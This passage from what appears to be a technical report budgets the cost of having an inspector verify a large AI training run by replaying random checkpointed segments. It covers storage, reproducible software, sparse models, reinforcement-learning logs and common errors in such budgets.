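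A longer run doesn't reduce the relative cost of slower training in the same way, because the slowdown affects every step. Measured slowdowns range from under 2% to about 400%, depending mostly on the software and on how many kinds of chip have to give the same result. None of the slowdowns in the table was measured on a model with more than 7 billion parameters, while the illustrative model has a trillion. DeepSeek trained a frontier-scale model reproducibly but did not report the overhead.

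A frontier developer could measure this part of the overhead by running the illustrative cluster for an hour with ordinary software and another hour with reproducible software. This would take 69,400 chip-hours and cost about $139,000, less than 0.1% of the run's total.

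## A complete budget for one large run, and what changes it

Checking the illustrative run would cost about $12 million, or 7.3% of the cost of the run itself, if each part of the check costs what seems most likely. Replay makes up only about a fifth of the bill. Most of the rest comes from slower training, storage, and chips that sit idle between replays.

### The bill

The plan divides the run into 1,830 segments of about 550 steps. The developer keeps every checkpoint for six months, and the inspector replays 29 random segments during training, on a guarded cluster of 1,024 chips. In millions of dollars, this costs:

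| Cost | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying 29 segments | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Storing checkpoints | 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Saving and logging | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Slower, reproducible training | 0.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Calibration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Inspector's hardware, beyond the replay | 0.8 | 3.0 | 16.8 |
| **Total** | **3.3** | **12.1** | **35.7** |
| **Share of the run's cost** | **2.0%** | **7.3%** | **21%** |

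In the central estimate, the replay takes 1.3 million chip-hours. The low figure is 14% smaller because Donaghy and colleagues saved that much by running a training step on one machine instead of six. The high figure is a third larger because it assumes the inspector is short of memory and has to repeat some of the arithmetic.

Storage costs $20 per TB-month in the central column, $1 (plus retrieval) in the low column and $28 in the high one.

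For saving and logging, the central column includes a six-second pause to save each checkpoint and another six seconds to hash it. The low column assumes that the developer would have saved at those moments anyway and that hashing takes almost no time. Donaghy and colleagues expect to get close to this by hashing on the AI chips instead of first copying the data to ordinary processors. In the high column, training stops for a full minute per checkpoint while the data reach shared storage. (The record of the training data costs about $10,000 to store, too little to show in the table.)

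The budget line for saving checkpoints excludes the time the developer would lose anyway to crashes and to the checkpoints that protect against them. Epoch AI estimates that these took up 2.1% of the training time of Llama 3.1 405B.

Reproducible software slows training by 0%, 2% or 5%, depending on the column. With exact results, the inspector doesn't need a tolerance, so calibration only requires a trial replay of one extra segment. The high column also includes the cost of a full calibration, because a developer could slow down its training and then find that the results still don't match on the inspector's chips.

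The hardware line covers only guards and idle chips, because the replay line already includes the cost of the chips while they are running replays. In the low column, the cluster does other useful work between replays, so the hardware line covers only the guards. In the high column, the inspector keeps the cluster all year for a single inspection.

The low total could fall to about 1.2% if segments were about 120 steps long, since storing the extra checkpoints in an archive costs very little. The high total requires everything to go badly at once, which seems unlikely. But nearly half of it comes from the idle cluster, and a government could easily pay that part if it set up an inspection site before it had many runs to inspect.

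### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption in the central column. Segments stay at 550 steps, and the inspector adds chips in groups of 1,024 when it needs more.

| Change | Total overhead |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| 59 draws, for a 95% chance of catching a developer that made up 5% of the run | 10.2% |
| Three parties each replay every drawn segment on their own chips | 13.2% |
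| The developer keeps every checkpoint for two years | 12.0% |
| Reproducible training is 5% slower instead of 2% | 10.3% |
| The inspector keeps the cluster all year for this one run | 16.4% |
| The developer already trains reproducibly | 5.3% |
| The inspector accepts results within a tolerance | 5.6% |
| Checkpoints go into archive storage | 5.8% |
| Chips cost $2.74 an hour instead of $2 | 6.7% |

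Some of the increases are avoidable. Two years of storage adds $7.9 million at ordinary cloud prices, but with archive storage the whole check would cost 6.0%, which is less than the central plan.

Doubling the draws raises the total to 10.2%, mainly because one group of 1,024 chips can't replay 59 segments of 550 steps in 100 days. If the segments were about 380 steps long, one group could finish in time. The extra replay would then use time when the chips would otherwise be idle, and the total would be about 8.1%. The cluster would be busy almost 80% of the time, so results would take a little longer.

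The cost of three separate replays is harder to reduce because each party needs its own cluster. Shorter segments would only leave those clusters idle for longer.

Combining the strict options (59 draws, three parties, two years of ordinary storage and a 5% slowdown) would make the check cost about 30% as much as the run. That is well above even Shavit's 20% yardstick, so negotiators would probably have to choose which of these requirements they cared about most.

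### How replay and storage scale

At the best segment length, replay and storage together cost 2√(ks/C) as a share of the run, where k is the number of draws, s is the cost of keeping one checkpoint and C is the cost of the run. For a dense model, s grows in proportion to the number of parameters. C grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The parameters cancel out, so the share depends on the tokens alone and falls with their square root:

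| Training tokens | Replay and storage, dense model of any size |
|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 6.3% |
| 20 trillion | 3.2% |
| 80 trillion | 1.6% |

If developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, a run with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times the tokens. Replay and storage would then fall from 3.2% to about 1.8% of the run's cost. A 2% slowdown would still add 2%, while guards would cost about the same number of dollars and so make up a smaller share.

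For sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, storage grows with the total number of parameters, but compute grows only with the active ones (those used for each token). This gives

share ≈ 3.2% × √(total parameters ÷ active parameters) × √(20 trillion ÷ tokens)

A model with 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones has a ratio of 20, so replay and storage rise from 3.2% of the run's cost to about 14%. Their dollar cost falls from $5.3 million to $1.2 million, but the run costs only $8.3 million.

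Real models are about this sparse. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

All three models used an optimizer called Muon for most or all of their parameters. It keeps one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two, which reduces a checkpoint from 12 bytes per parameter to about 8. The table uses the same chips, prices and number of draws as the illustrative run:

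| Model | Total ÷ active | Tokens | Share with Adam | Share with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical sparse model | 20 | 20 trillion | 14% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 33 trillion | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 32 trillion | 12% | 10% |
| Trinity Large | 31 | 17 trillion | 19% | 16% |

Kimi-K3, an even larger open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). If it were trained on 20 trillion tokens (a guess) with Adam, its share would be about 16%.

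These figures are probably somewhat too high. Sparse models often run at less than the 40% chip efficiency assumed here, which makes the run more expensive and storage a smaller share of its cost.

The easiest remedy is cheaper storage. Moving the checkpoints from $20 to $1 per TB-month exactly offsets a sparsity ratio of 20 and brings the share back to 3.2%. Drawing segments every ten days and deleting the rest would save nearly as much. Either way, the best plan has about 1,830 segments instead of 410.

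Guards are a bigger problem for a run this cheap. At $820,000 for 100 days, they would add another 10% to the cost of an $8.3 million run. The inspector would need to check several runs at the same site to spread the expense.

A sparse model's checkpoint may also have to include more than the current weights. When the training error suddenly jumped, DeepSeek went back to a slightly earlier point in training, then for a while chose each token's experts using weights from some steps before the current one. To replay one of those segments, an inspector would need either the older weights or a record of which experts were chosen, as well as a note of where the developer went back.

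### When half the compute is reinforcement learning

The budget so far covers only pre-training. Published figures for reinforcement learning's share of compute vary widely, but half is plausible for a 2026 model.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, but the trend suggests a larger share for big ones.

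Olmo 3, an open family of language models, is at the low end. The last stages of training for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, mostly reinforcement learning, took about 8% of the chip-hours in that model's final run (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). Composer 1.5, a programming model from Cursor, is at the high end. Its later training used more compute than its pre-training, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), which is a weaker source because it is an agency's blog post.

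Each stage's share of a run also depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their rated speed during reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% during pre-training. At the middle of each range, an operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. A run with a third of its operations in reinforcement learning and the rest in pre-training would then spend half its chip-hours on reinforcement learning.

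Suppose the illustrative run continues with another 100 days of reinforcement learning, which takes another 83 million chip-hours and brings the total cost to $333 million. Suppose also that generating answers takes 80% of the new chip-hours and updating the weights takes 20%. This split is a guess, but Morrison and colleagues found that generating a batch of answers took about eight times as long as training on it.

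#### What the developer has to log

The inspector needs the same checkpoints as before and a log of the model's answers, tool outputs and rewards, along with the random seed for each answer. The log also has to cover:

- **Weight versions:** which version of the weights produced each token. Morrison and colleagues describe a system that updates the weights while the model is still writing, so a single answer can come from several versions.
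- **Scores:** the evidence behind each reward. The developers of the models in *Thomson* (2026) kept 32 extra chips running throughout each reinforcement learning stage so that a language model could grade the answers. DeepSeek has the model in training grade some of its own answers. The inspector needs the grader's output, and its weights too if the inspector wants to check that output.
- **Unfinished answers:** every answer that the developer started, including those it threw away.

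Unfinished answers are easy to overlook. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting interrupted answers from scratch would bias the training toward shorter answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. A dishonest developer could bias the training on purpose by discarding answers it didn't like, and every answer left in the log would still be genuine. If the developer had to commit to each request before the model started writing, the missing answers would be detectable.

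To recover from interruptions, DeepSeek already logs each token as the model generates it, along with every command and result from the model's tools. It notes that regenerating the text would take more computing than keeping the log. A developer with a system like this may only need to keep its logs longer.

The logs are cheap to store. At the middle of Epoch AI's range, 80% of the chip-hours would produce about 15 trillion tokens. Storing each token together with its probability in eight bytes would take 120 TB, which costs $14,400 for six months. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens and each came with 1.3 MB of tool output, the logs would grow to about 2 PB and cost around $240,000 over the same period.

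In DeepSeek's last stage of training, the final model writes text and learns to imitate the predictions that more than ten specialised models make on it. To replay this stage, an inspector needs the weights of every specialised model. These would take up only a few dozen terabytes, but the inspector would also have to check the reinforcement learning that each of those models went through.

#### Regenerating the answers or accepting them

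The inspector also draws 29 segments from the reinforcement learning stage. It can accept the logged answers and replay only the updates, or it can regenerate all the answers in those segments.

| What the inspector repeats | Replay and storage for this stage | Whole check, as a share of the combined run |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | $2.4 million | 6% |
| Updates and answers, with 2% slower software | $5.3 million | 7% |
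| Updates and answers, with 34% slower generation | $5.3 million | 20% |

SGLang's batch-invariant kernels have a 34% overhead. This would add about $45 million, because the developer would have to use the kernels for the entire stage.

Replaying only the updates takes less compute, but it leaves 67 million chip-hours, or 40% of the combined run, unchecked. The inspector would have to take the developer's word that the chips were generating answers during those hours and not, for instance, training a second model.

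A small sample of answers would close most of this gap. If 1% of the answers in a segment were fabricated, a random sample of 300 would include at least one fabricated answer about 95% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Sampling 300 answers from each of 29 segments would total 87 million tokens and take about 400 chip-hours at the speed assumed above.

Getting exact matches takes more computation. Cankaya found that the number of texts in a batch can affect the results, but the content of the other texts doesn't. The developer could therefore keep its fast software and log how many requests each chip was handling at every token, and the inspector would fill the other places in the batch with any text. If a chip handles 100 requests at once, this multiplies the work by 100, but it would still cost less than $80,000.

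Replaying the updates and regenerating a few hundred answers per segment therefore looks like the best combination. It would take about 6% of the compute used for the combined run, but nobody seems to have tested it on a large run.

### Errors that make a budget wrong

A budget that leaves out the optimizer's averages and counts only the weights uses 4 bytes per parameter instead of 12, so storage for the illustrative run appears to cost $0.9 million instead of $2.6 million. A reader can check for this error by dividing the total storage by the number of checkpoints and the number of parameters, which should give about 12 bytes for Adam and 8 for Muon. Without the averages, even an honest replay would fail, because the optimizer would take different steps from the start. The checkpoints in *OVIG*, which tested plain gradient descent, would be three times as large with Adam.

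A 2% slowdown costs $3.4 million over the whole run, but a budget that mistakenly applies it only to the 29 replayed segments would show about $53,000. Setting the number of draws to zero reveals the mistake, because a correct budget for the illustrative run would still include $6.4 million in extra costs for storage, saving and slower training.

It is a mistake to budget for replaying a fixed share of a run's segments instead of a fixed number of draws. At 5%, the inspector would replay 92 of the illustrative run's 1,830 segments for $8.3 million, although 29 draws would be enough and would cost $2.6 million. In a run with only 100 segments, 5% is five draws, which is too few for a reliable check. A budget with this mistake shows the same replay percentage for every run and leaves out the number of draws.

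The $4.9 million rent for the inspector's cluster already includes the $2.6 million of chip time for the replay, so a budget that adds the two counts that chip time twice.

A budget **ignores calibration** if it sets a tolerance but includes no cost for measuring how much honest replays differ. Training five 550-step segments and replaying them on one type of chip to measure this costs about $0.9 million. *OVIG* warns that its limits may stop working after a substantial change to the model, training settings, software or hardware, so the developer may have to pay for calibration more than once. Large runs often include such changes. For example, DeepSeek trained its models on texts of up to 4,000 tokens at first, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million, and changed how attention worked during training. If the illustrative run needed a new calibration for each of four such stages, calibration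 would cost $3.6 million, more than the replay itself.
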